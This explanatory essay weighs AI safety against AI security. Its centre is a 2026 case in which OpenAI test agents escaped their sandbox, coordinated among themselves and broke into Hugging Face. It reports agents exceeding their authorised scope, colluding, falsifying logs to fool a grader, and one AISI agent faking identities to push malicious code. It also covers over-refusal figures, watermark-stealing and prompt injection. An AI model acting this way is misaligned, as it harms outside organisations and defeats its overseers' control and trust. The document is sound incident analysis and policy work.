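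If developers were never liable for misuse that involved defeating a guardrail, they would have a legal reason to install guardrails but much less reason to make them hard to defeat. A law that imposes a duty of care, as the draft Senate bill would, could avoid this by stating that reasonable care includes resistance to foreseeable attacks. Courts would still need a way to judge how much resistance is reasonable. The time and money testers needed to break a safeguard would be better evidence than the fact that somebody broke it.

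## Is an AI agent that breaks into other systems a safety failure or a security failure?

Misuse involves a person who wants the harm, even if that person is never found. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody wanted the break-in, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet altogether.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI, the developer, published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers who had spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading what the agents had written.

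The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to retrieve a hidden string of characters using only that flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many of those are unintentionally impossible, because the flaw can't be used to reach the string. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products, and let many run for days. About 95% of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

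OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. By 8 July, agents stuck on impossible tasks were leaving messages for one another on an internal service for installing software, which also gave them a way onto the internet. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, then found previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform.

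Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI had still not noticed it. Meanwhile, the agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of machines on 19 July. That set off an OpenAI alarm the same day, and OpenAI staff connected the two intrusions the next day. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

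The agents' motive is less certain. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described a plot to steal the answers to the test. METR thinks most of the agents instead hoped Hugging Face's files would reveal how an automated marker worked. They had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings within hours, but they believed the marker would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed.

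METR had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60% seemed mainly interested in the marking and about 30% in solutions or other agents' work, but METR had no time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI calls looking up solutions a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' worry about marking. The difference matters because an agent that investigates the marker is trying to defeat a check on its own conduct, not just taking a shortcut by looking up answers.

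Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could redact anything not already public. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the intrusion went. Because there was too much text for its staff to read, METR left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR isn't confident it would have noticed if the model had lied. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

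In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist James Mickens says that a "healthy minority" of security researchers distrust such disclosures and suspect that companies make them to advertise how powerful their models are. That motive is hard to believe in the Hugging Face incident, because the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected its agents to it.

### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

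Two more disclosures soon followed. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests involving another company's environment and got into the real systems of three organisations. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (Sancho, 2026) says that a configuration error had exposed those systems and that the model treated them as part of the exercise.

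On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a case in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several online identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alarm and has found no resulting harm.

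AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped from its test environment. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

### Why the case fits both fields

The Hugging Face break-in was a safety failure by Lin and colleagues' intent test, because no person meant any harm. But that classification would have been little help to Hugging Face's staff, who had to shut out an intruder using other people's credentials and work out what it had taken, just as they would with a criminal gang.

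Qi and colleagues' test depends on what needs protecting, so it gives a different answer for each company. OpenAI had a safety failure because its system harmed the outside world, while Hugging Face had a security failure because outsiders harmed its system. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own network, so OpenAI had a security failure as well.

The argument since July has mostly been about which failure came first and which one to fix.

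### The case for a failure of alignment

Safety researchers can point to what the agents wrote. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% joined the attack. Some agents refused, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But in about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

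Training seems to have encouraged this conduct, and a stronger barrier would not remove the tendency towards it. OpenAI found that probing of its infrastructure and unauthorised messaging became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced the probing.

The agents also experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. The agents were trying to fool the marker and rarely reasoned about fooling people. If a later model used the same technique on human reviewers, an investigation like METR's might have no reliable evidence.

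AISI's case strengthens the argument because it involved another developer's model and could not be blamed on a broken barrier. The fear is that agents will learn to hide their reasoning as they become more capable, and that such incidents will then become more common and more damaging. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to face the attack's implications.

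### The case for neglected precautions

Security practitioners can take most of their argument from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI put agents with strong hacking skills in closed environments that shared a service with internet access. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, agents caused an outage by overloading the service. The leaders handling the outage did not know what the messages meant, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning elsewhere, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

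Sancho, a researcher at the security company TrendAI, argues that companies should worry less about how intelligent a model is and more about its authority, meaning what it can reach and is permitted to do. Security teams already limit people and software to the access they need, and he wants them to do the same with agents. Ordinary precautions also limited the damage in July, when Hugging Face cut off the intruders and a human maintainer read the code that AISI's agent submitted.

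Sancho goes too far when he says that the models simply pursued the goals people gave them. He was writing on 10 August, before METR reported that OpenAI's instructions had told the agents to use only the intended flaw. The agents broke that instruction to get a passing mark. They also used previously unknown flaws to get out of an environment OpenAI had tested, so a routine checklist might not have stopped them.

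OpenAI's claim about its monitors needs some caution too. It applies to the system in use in late August, after OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring techniques. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is also hardly traditional security, and AI safety researchers did much to develop this kind of monitoring.

### Mainly a security story, with unfinished remedies

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, side mostly with the security practitioners. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that OpenAI did not use them adequately. But they don't think companies can control agents just by applying 30-year-old security methods. They argue that controlling more capable agents will take new research, usable tools, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They expect extra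 money to do more good in control than in alignment, and are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up.

They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The security reading is therefore less comforting than it sounds, because effective precautions don't protect anyone if developers in a hurry keep leaving them out.

AI safety and cybersecurity specialists don't mix much. Booth (2026), *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, describes them as clashing over how to keep AI under control and who decides whether it is safe. In Lee (2026), *Secure What Is Already Here*, a security specialist complains that a September briefing of American senators on the dangers of AI included nobody from cybersecurity or incident response. One of the briefers, Ajeya Cotra, had just helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in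 for METR. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* describes an attempt to sell AI security services. It reports that most organisations had little interest in long-term safety but cared about privacy, compliance and reputation, which were often the same problem in another form.

In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which presents both the safety and security interpretations and calls for remedies for each.

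### The agent as an untrusted insider

Google DeepMind and the EU's Code of Practice already treat a model as a possible insider threat, like an employee who might abuse their access. This lets a security team act without first deciding whether the agent is malicious, misaligned or confused. After its own incident, AISI similarly concluded that evaluators should assume a capable model may exceed its remit, and should limit in advance what it could do.

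Unlike an AI agent, an employee has a salary to lose and may fear prison. Companies also count on most of their staff being honest, which is why they ask a second person to approve anything dangerous. A second approval gives little protection when the approver is a copy of the same model. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined the attack and approved one another's actions. One paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent sent it a "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

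An insider also needs some access to be useful. A company that sells an agent to manage a hospital's software has to let it change that software, and how much it can safely allow depends on how the agent behaves when nobody stops it. The scientists' letter likewise says that the actions a containment system permits should reflect how well people can predict what the model will do. If the agent is treated as an insider, then, the first step is to restrict and monitor it. The remaining dispute is over how much access it should have, and resolving that requires evidence about alignment.

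### What developers should do and report

If the main failure was alignment, the developer should find out how the model behaves when a task is impossible, train it to stop and ask, and delay more powerful models until it does. If the main failure was security, the developer should control the environment the model runs in. The letter's signatories want developers to deny internet access by default to models that can hack.

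OpenAI has done some of both. It isolated its test environments and now requires monitoring when models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools in tests or training. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also began training its models to report broken tasks and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

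The two readings also call for different reports. A victim needs to know quickly how the intruder got in and what it took. ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. Alignment researchers need the agents' reasoning, their training history and the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for companies to log all such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst. The letter would make reports of containment failures compulsory. They would be recorded by an international body and eventually published.

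California's SB 53 would cover little of this, because nobody at Hugging Face was killed or injured. Its rule on models that deceive their developers might apply, but the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated grader that did not exist.

### Who should pay?

Hacking offences usually require a person who knowingly enters a system without permission, and no one at OpenAI did so. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts could still attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people or companies behind it. Courts cannot observe anyone's mind, so they already infer intent from conduct or impute it for a practical purpose. The law firm Jones Walker gives the example of employers, who are held responsible for what their employees do.

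However, an employer is generally liable only for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. OpenAI could argue that its agents went outside their task when they attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could reply that the agents attacked it to pass OpenAI's test.

Negligence avoids the question of what the agent intended and asks whether the developer was careful enough. American courts sometimes use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if

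B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose agents in a test had shut down the hospital's network, at a cost of $100 million, and live monitoring would have cost the developer $500,000. If the chance of such an accident was 1%, P × L is $1 million and the developer was negligent. If it was 0.1%, P × L is $100,000 and it was not.

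Much therefore depends on what the developer should have known. As Jones Walker notes, the law can attribute employees' knowledge to their company. The hospital's lawyer would argue that a developer whose team saw agents reach the internet in May could no longer call the risk remote in July.

The security reading helps the victim in such a case because it implies that a cheap precaution would have worked. The alignment reading is more awkward for both sides. If no affordable barrier could have contained the model, the burden of precaution (B) becomes what is lost by not running the test at all, and a court would have to decide whether the test was worth the danger.

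*Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) warns that it may become extremely difficult to tell whether an autonomous tool's effects were intended, foreseeable or accidental. The Hugging Face case is easier than most because OpenAI kept the agents' written reasoning. Any liability rule would work better if it included a duty to keep such records.

TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear* argues that an agent's autonomy gives nobody immunity. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wants the developers to describe a realistic system of accountability. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026), he distinguishes what criminals can do with AI from people losing control of their own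 agents, and finds it absurd that losing control might be the greater danger.

Liability could also make companies more secretive, since every transcript they share may be used as evidence against them. METR writes that it knew while drafting its report that the report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem. So would separating the technical inquiry from the question of blame, as French air accident investigators do.

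### What would settle the argument

It would help to know whether precautions available in July would have been enough. OpenAI measured one of them afterwards. With the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. That sounds decisive, but OpenAI was running a very large number of agents. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of breaking into something, so that the expected number of break-ins is 100. A hundredfold reduction brings the expected number down to one. If the agents act independently, the probability of at least one break-in is still

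1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The real agents also shared what they found, so one success could spread to hundreds of others.

A better test would be to run the same research model in a sealed copy of the July environment, with the missing precautions switched on and outside red-teamers looking for gaps. METR could not query the model, which OpenAI has locked away. If the precautions held, the case for treating break-ins during tests of this kind as security failures would be much stronger. The result would be less conclusive for deployed agents, because a customer cannot disconnect an agent from the systems it is supposed to manage.

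The alignment reading depends more on whether such conduct grows with capability. AISI's figures are some evidence that it might. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in none of the 44 runs with the other five models. By the rule of three, the true rate for those five could still be as high as about 7%, which is well below Mythos 5's 21%. But the runs were not independent, since some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and a single agent took most of the actions in one campaign. AISI also doesn't rank the seven models by capability.

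The Hugging Face incident suggests that alignment work might achieve more than Kapoor and Narayanan expect. About 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's research model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If similar numbers of agents were launched on each model, training would explain the difference better than capability, but neither OpenAI nor METR gives those numbers.

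The evidence so far favours treating what went wrong in July as a security failure, because OpenAI missed several chances to notice or stop the agents. It is much less informative about a future model that hides its reasoning. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, but we cannot identify a trend from incident counts without also knowing the number of runs. Developers could publish both numbers for successive models given the same impossible tasks under the same restrictions.

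## When does a measure for one weaken the other?

Safety and security measures conflict when protecting against one cause of harm increases another. Evidence that helps outsiders find a model's faults can also help attackers. A model trained to resist attack may refuse honest users' requests, and an urgent security patch may bring down the system it is meant to protect. Labels identify the AI-generated content that honest users produce, but they can make an unlabelled forgery look genuine.

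### Disclosure and secrecy

Outside researchers can find faults that a developer has missed, but only if they can see how the model behaves and how the developer tested it. The same details may show an attacker which weaknesses to exploit or a competitor what to copy.

Anthropic faced this choice in November 2026. It had given METR internal data so METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, and an outside scientist might have read it differently.

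Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Three weeks earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it had given two reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The November redactions rest on the commercial reason. There is also a safety argument for them, because publishing methods that speed up AI development could help less careful developers catch up. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic was acting on that argument and how much it was protecting its lead.

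Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, pointed out that a company can show a committee its commercial secrets without publishing them, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would meet Anthropic's stated objection, provided the committee can keep it secret.

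A confidential copy would help Parliament but not scientists. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Outside scientists have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do, so they may weigh its risks differently. Publication also lets them judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but METR's November assessment falls well short of this ideal.

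Giving evaluators more access also gives attackers new targets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and run up a substantial bill. Two months later, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

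The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice asks developers to give evaluators adequate access to a model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need that version because refusals hide what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. A thief would want it for the same reason, so developers must secure the tests, and outside evaluators must have suitable information security of their own. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) examines remote testing, with safeguards for both the evaluators and the developer's data. In principle, remote testing allows the weights to stay on the developer's computers.

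The best available compromise is to give some readers more detail than others. Under the European Commission's Code, the AI Office receives a developer's risk report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. If the public needs a summary to assess or reduce the risk, it gets one that omits details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. If independent evaluators find a problem in a released model, the developer can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

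METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Developers could go further by stating whether each removal was meant to guard against attackers or competitors, and when that reason will no longer apply.

### Resistance to attack and everyday accuracy

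An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. An attacker can make one call a frog a truck by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. To prevent this, developers use adversarial training: they search for the most damaging small change to each training picture, then teach the classifier the right answer for the altered version. In the notation used earlier for average and greatest loss, the task is:

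Choose s to minimise Σ p(x) · max L(s, x + δ), summed over all inputs x.

Here δ is the change to the picture, and "max" selects the worst change within a set limit.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

| Training | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under a strong attack |
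| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training greatly reduced errors under attack but raised errors on ordinary pictures from 4.8% to 12.7%. If every mistake mattered equally, the training would be worthwhile only when attackers altered more than about 16% of the pictures. A security engineer would object that mistakes don't matter equally, because an attacker chooses which pictures to alter and will pick the ones that matter most.

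In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) suggested that classifiers learn faint patterns that help with ordinary pictures but that an attacker can easily reverse. A classifier that ignores these patterns is harder to fool but has less information to use when classifying ordinary pictures. Some of the robustness is still useful when there is no attacker. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Dietterich, who found that a defence attackers had already bypassed could still help classifiers handle common distortions.

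In language models, the tradeoff appears mainly as refusals of harmless requests. A nurse who asks how much paracetamol is fatal probably wants to treat an overdose, but a poisoner might ask the same thing. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) tested 32 models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sounded dangerous. Models that refused more of the harmful requests usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation close to 0.9, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. This compares different models, so it doesn't prove that strengthening one model's defences must make it refuse more harmless requests.

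Anthropic's experience suggests that developers can considerably reduce how often safeguards refuse harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters that check a model's requests and answers. An early version withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests. An improved version cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a later system that refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

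These are Anthropic's own measurements, and an average doesn't show which users are most affected. A filter against biological weapons will presumably affect a microbiologist far more often than somebody learning French.

The compromise is to make safeguards narrow and give vetted professionals more latitude, as some developers already do for hacking. The European Commission's Code encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening a model's biomedical abilities, though it acknowledges that these take more work. Developers should also publish the rate of wrongful refusals beside the jailbreak rate, because a model that refuses every request would have a jailbreak rate of zero. Users also need a fallback. A silent refusal could be as deadly as a wrong ranking, so if a filter stops the hospital's triage assistant from assessing an overdose, the software should alert a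 nurse at once.

### Urgent patches and working systems

A patch may remove behaviour that a hospital's other software depends on, and the hospital may not find out until it tests the two together. But testing delays installation, which gives attackers time to compare the old and new versions, work out which flaw the patch fixes, and exploit it. Installing the patch without enough testing protects confidentiality and integrity at some risk to availability.

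The clearest example of a security update causing harm is from July 2024, before the current rush to fix flaws found by AI. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty threat-detection software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

The evidence from November 2026 is less clear. On 13 November, a system overload halted flights across the United States. JPMorgan Chase had technical trouble on 16 November. The next day, some of Apple's services failed after an internal update, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down. ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down, defense official* (2026) reported all four incidents. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there was no evidence of an attack in any of them and that their causes differed.

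The official explanation for the NSA outage is patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, first said generally that such disruptions happen when many organisations patch and upgrade old systems. He then linked the NSA's outage specifically to patching PHP, software that runs many websites, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the same explanation to several other sources. The NSA itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which could include patching.

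AI's role is only suspected. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that AI was finding flaws so quickly that organisations were under pressure to patch many at once, on systems not built for that pace. In the same statement, quoted by ABC News, he said that the incidents still needed investigation. His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that AI found the PHP flaws, or that patching grounded the flights or disrupted the bank.

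The number of patches does matter. If each patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage, a hospital that installs ten a month can expect an outage about every ten months, while one that installs 100 can expect an outage every month.

Installing patches in stages is the best compromise for most flaws. The hospital updates a few of its less critical computers first, checks that everything still works, and then updates the rest. After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike promised to stage its own updates. How long to wait depends on both risks. Suppose an attack through the flaw would cost the hospital £10 million, and an outage would cost £2 million. If a day of testing cuts the chance of an outage from 5% to 1%, it saves 4% of £2 million, or £80,000, on average. If the chance of an attack that day is 0.5%, waiting costs £50,000 on average, so the hospital should test first. If criminals are already using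 the flaw and the chance is 2%, waiting costs £200,000, so the hospital should patch immediately.

When neither risk is tolerable, the hospital can switch off the vulnerable feature until it has finished testing. It should also keep the previous version ready to restore and have a way to rank patients on paper.

Lin and colleagues warn that fixing one harmful behaviour in an AI model may introduce another, or leave a subtler way round the model's defences. The developer should therefore repeat both its red-teaming and its tests of ordinary use after each fix.

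### Marking AI-generated content

Developers can mark AI-generated content with a visible label, information attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the content. Honest users have little reason to remove these marks, but forgers do, and a screenshot is often enough to remove information attached to an image file.

Watermarks in text are harder to see and remove. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) use a secret key and the preceding word to divide the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, then make the model favour green ones. (Strictly, the model works with words and parts of words.) Anyone with the key can count the green words later. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, the test for a text of T words containing G green ones is:

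z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

The result, z, is how many standard deviations the number of green words is above the number expected by chance. In a 200-word text, chance would produce about 100 green words. If the text contains 150, z is about 7.1, and the probability of a z at least that high without a watermark is less than one in a trillion.

If a forger rewrites half the text by hand, the untouched half still has about 75 green words and the rewritten half has about 50, so the total falls to 125 and z to about 3.5. This is below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest, so the forged text would pass as human. At that threshold, about one unmarked text in 30,000 would be wrongly flagged.

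Some attackers have better methods than rewriting by hand. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) learned enough about several watermarks from a model's answers to remove or counterfeit them more than 80% of the time on average, for under $50. A counterfeit watermark could make a student's own essay look machine-written. Someone who runs a downloaded model can often just leave the watermark out.

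Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect, using methods that are robust "as far as this is technically feasible". China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible and hidden labels and forbid people to remove or forge them maliciously. Such laws may show people where most AI-generated content comes from without stopping fraud. Widespread labelling could even help forgers, because people used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabelled picture is genuine.

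Governments should therefore set one goal for how much ordinary AI-generated content carries a mark, and another for how much effort it takes to remove or counterfeit a mark. Software that checks for marks should report a missing mark as "unknown", never as "human-made". For important documents, it is safer to prove which ones are genuine. A hospital can use a secret key to add a digital signature to its letters. The signature shows that the hospital issued the letter and that nobody has altered it since, regardless of whether a doctor or an AI system wrote it.

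### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures reduce harm whatever its cause. A measure that lowers the loss L(s, x) for every input lowers both the average loss, which matters most for accidents, and the greatest loss, which matters most for attacks. Adversarial training creates a conflict because it lowers the loss for altered pictures but raises it for some ordinary ones.

**Limited permissions** cap the damage a system can do. If the triage assistant can propose a ranking but cannot change a prescription, no training error, hidden instruction or misaligned aim can make it change one, as long as the limit holds. The limit has to be enforced outside the model, in software the model cannot alter. Staff also need a way to override it in an emergency, or it could lock out the people who need to intervene, as the cockpit door did.

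**Logging** helps investigators tell a fault from an attack. In its Code, the European Commission asks developers to record the chain of events in a serious incident, the inputs and outputs, and any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed. Developers must keep these records for at least five years. The Commission also expects them to start collecting information before an incident, since it may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices one. The agents in OpenAI's July tests experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, so a developer should store logs where its models cannot edit them. A hospital's logs also contain patients' details, which makes them worth stealing, so the hospital should encrypt them and restrict who can read them.

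Staged release limits how many people a fault or an attack can reach before the developer responds. Suppose an AI assistant makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 requests. A hospital making 500 requests a day would see one such mistake every 20 days on average, while a country making two million would see 200 a day. A small trial also gives attackers fewer targets.

But a trial without incidents is better evidence about accidents than about attacks, because the nurses in the first hospital are probably not trying to break the assistant. The developer should give red-teamers access at the same stage. It should also wait before publishing the weights, because it cannot recall them.

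## How can a decision-maker act on both without confusing them?

A decision-maker can start from the harms to prevent, and only then ask what might cause each one. Accidents and attacks then become different paths to the same harm, so nobody has to decide which team a harm belongs to before acting on it. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the harms the organisation cannot accept, and who would suffer them.
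2. Draw the chain of control: which people and programs give orders to which others, and what information comes back to them.
3. For each harm, ask separately how it could arise by accident, through a hostile person, or through a model acting against its developer's intent.
4. Give each path its own evidence, measures, owner and reporting route.
5. Before paying for a measure, check what it would do to the other paths.

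The list of harms and the chain of control come from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a published method from safety engineering, and the question about hostile people comes from its security extension. The question about the model is adapted from the untrusted-insider approach of Google DeepMind and the EU's Code of Practice. Safety cases and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework help with evidence and owners. The procedure combines all of these in one table and checks every measure against every path, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

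### From harms to causes

Suppose a public agency uses an AI agent to award £500 heating grants. The agent reads each application and its supporting letters, decides whether the applicant qualifies, and issues the payment if so.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the four stages of STPA. Analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes the people concerned want to avoid, and hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the agency, one loss would be a grant going to the wrong person, and a matching hazard would be the agent accepting new bank details that nobody has verified.

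The analysts then draw the control structure. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. The agent controls payments, and the staff control the agent by setting its rules and suspending it when necessary.

The next stage is to take each order in the diagram and ask how it could become unsafe. STPA offers four possibilities:

- nobody gives the order when it is needed, so an eligible family gets no grant
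- somebody gives it when it does harm, so a person who doesn't qualify gets one
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, such as a payment before the identity check
- it lasts for the wrong length of time, such as a hold on a suspicious payment that continues until the family's heating is cut off

Finally, the analysts look for the circumstances that could produce each unsafe order, including broken parts and cases where every program works as designed. For example, if an applicant moves house, the agent may check the old address a day before the council updates its records, and the family then goes unpaid.

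The security extension, STPA-Sec, keeps these stages and adds deliberate causes. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), Young and Leveson introduced it to focus attention on a system's vulnerabilities rather than the threats against it. The agency cannot control who wants to rob it, but it can decide whether a letter alone is enough to change a bank account. A forged letter or a badly scanned one could send the money to the wrong account, and a phone call to the applicant would catch either problem.

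A charity's covering letter containing the words "please treat this application as approved" might also mislead the agent. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) calls this kind of accident unintentional prompt injection.

STPA-Sec started from safety, so it can miss security problems that don't endanger anybody. A later method, STPA-SafeSec, was designed to include them, and another, STPA-Priv, covers privacy. The agency should therefore include stolen data in its list of harms even if no applicant would be injured.

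### How well does joint analysis work on AI?

In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) tested STPA-Sec in a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University. In the wargame, a swarm of AI-run drones guarded the perimeter of a base under one human operator. The defenders used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose countermeasures. The attackers used a modified version and knew only part of how the drone system worked.

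The attackers came up with 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 at least partly succeeded. Disguising enemy troops as friendly ones failed because the defenders had given their own side machine-readable tags. Decoys that drew a drone away from the real threat succeeded because the defenders had no countermeasure. The players could not determine in the wargame whether patterned patches would hide a person from the drones' cameras, because that required practical tests.

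Both teams listed the same four losses, although they ranked them differently. The hazards they listed mostly matched too, but only the attackers identified the one closest to loss of control, that a drone might become uncontrollable.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. This is hard to judge from one exercise with no comparison team using a different method, because anticipating 10 of 21 attacks might be much better than usual or no better at all. The defenders still missed 11 attacks, so an organisation should not treat its own completed analysis as proof that it has found everything.

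In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) automated part of STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning. Their tool identifies the technologies in each connected device, looks up their known vulnerabilities, and uses a language model to describe how an attacker could feed in false data. In one example, a glucose meter sends readings through a phone to a model that calculates a diabetic's insulin dose. An attacker who alters the readings on the way can cause a wrong dose without touching the model.

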